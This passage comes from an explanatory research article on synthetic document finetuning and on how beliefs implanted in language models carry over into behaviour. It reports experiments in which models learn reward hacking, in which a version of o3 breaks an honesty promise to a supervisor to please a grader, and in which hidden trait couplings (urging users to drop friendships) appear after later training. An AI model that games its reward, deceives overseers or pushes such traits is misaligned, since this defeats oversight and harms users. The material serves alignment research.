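| SDF model | Learned to hack | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |
| SDF model | Loopholes closed | 0.298 | 0.334 | 0.036 |

On this measure, learning to hack raised the SDF model's score about four times as much as the original model's. Most of that rise must come from the hacking, because the SDF model's score changed little when the loopholes were closed.

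The SDF model also learned to hack sooner, usually within 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps, as expected for a model trained on so many documents about hacking. Starting earlier didn't lead to more reinforcement of hacking, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Once every attempt cheats successfully, there is almost nothing left to reinforce, and misalignment stopped rising at that point.

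Inoculation prompting, by contrast, kept misalignment in the original Llama close to the level of models that had never learned to hack. It also reduced misalignment in the SDF model, although one of the two prompts did so unreliably. This reduction is odd if the model had really absorbed the documents, because the prompts only repeated what it was already supposed to believe.

### Why approval did not protect the model

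Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened the model's existing link between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed any benefit from the favourable framing. This would explain why the SDF models did worse than models trained without the documents. If the implanted belief had simply had no effect, the two should have done about equally well. Training a model on the same amount of neutral text about reward hacking would test this explanation directly. If its misalignment rose as much, the cause would be the documents' subject rather than the particular belief.

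The documents may also have taught something slightly different from what the programming tasks called for. In the published example, a good AI system finds a loophole and tells its developers about it, and one of the multiple-choice questions praises a system that reports the flaw it has found. The programming tasks rewarded exploiting a flaw, whether or not the model reported it. So a model could believe everything in those documents and still regard silent cheating as wrong.

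However, the SDF model did judge the actual cheating programs more favourably than the original Llama did, though it may still have found fault with them. Jose and Stastny say that documents about the specific hacks in their environment might have worked better. They also tested only one model in one environment, and they used LoRA, so training all the weights might have changed the result.

Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the eleven tests would have predicted the wrong outcome. The model approved of reward hacking, applied the belief to related work and defended it in debate, but it still became more misaligned than it would have without training on the documents.

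### Facts, values and goals

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment the models expressed when answering direct questions on these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks.

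The October study found that SDF claims do carry over into such tasks. The obvious difference is that its claims were factual. Slocum and colleagues say they did not study normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what is good or right. Perhaps SDF can teach a model facts that it acts on but can't as easily give it values.

That can't be quite right as it stands, because the ICML documents also presented their content as fact. I'd put the difference elsewhere.

 

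A fact guides action only in combination with a goal. In the smart-oven task, the user's goal is a well-baked cake, and the implanted claim determines the temperature. A fact about factory farming wouldn't change which recipe a model recommends unless the model also gave weight to animal welfare.

An experiment with OpenAI's o3 shows how much the goal can matter. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) took two versions of the model from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the automated grader rewards. In one task, the model had to break a promise of honesty to a supervisor to finish its work.

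| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The same pair of beliefs made a difference of 16 percentage points in the earlier version and 78 in the later one. The researchers think this is because further reinforcement learning had made the model more inclined to seek the grader's approval. If so, a model may firmly hold an implanted belief that barely affects its behavior, because it has little reason to act on it.

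The form of the training may also matter. The ICML researchers also trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. This training had less effect as questions moved further from politics, but it still affected the models' behavior on a downstream task that measured gender bias. The researchers concluded that stated preferences carry over into action more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. However, the conversations differed from the documents in both format and subject, so either difference could explain the result.

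Training a model on documents about itself can change its behaviour. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Claude as either prone or averse to reward hacking, without showing examples of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent with the first set and fell to 3.5 per cent with the second. Realistic further training removed the most harmful effects and weakened the others.

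Anthropic has since reported using SDF to align Claude, with documents that reflect the principles in Claude's constitution, which sets out how it should behave. Together with example responses and reinforcement learning, the documents helped reduce misaligned behaviour in tests unlike the training material. So documents about values can change behaviour, though these reinforced what the rest of the training taught, whereas Jose and Stastny's documents had to work against it.

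### Effects that appear only after more training

Documents can also affect a model's behavior in ways that no test at the time would reveal. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on documents about fictional characters who each have two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training on the documents about Ducky, the models showed no sign of discouraging friendships.

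After the researchers trained the models to explain science like a rubber duck, the models also began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three such characters, the untargeted trait rose from 0 per cent of responses to between 23 and 93 per cent. Models that had not been trained on the documents never showed the trait after the same later training. When the researchers instead trained Qwen on a similar trait, the untargeted trait appeared in at most 10 per cent of responses, so further training in general wasn't the cause.

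These documents created a new link between two traits, which is easier than breaking an old one, as Jose and Stastny's experiment with consequentialist reasoning also suggests. The link could also pass through a third trait. When a second set of documents described a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, training Qwen only on the rubber-duck style led it to recommend whisky in 64 per cent of responses, although no document had mentioned both the style and whisky.
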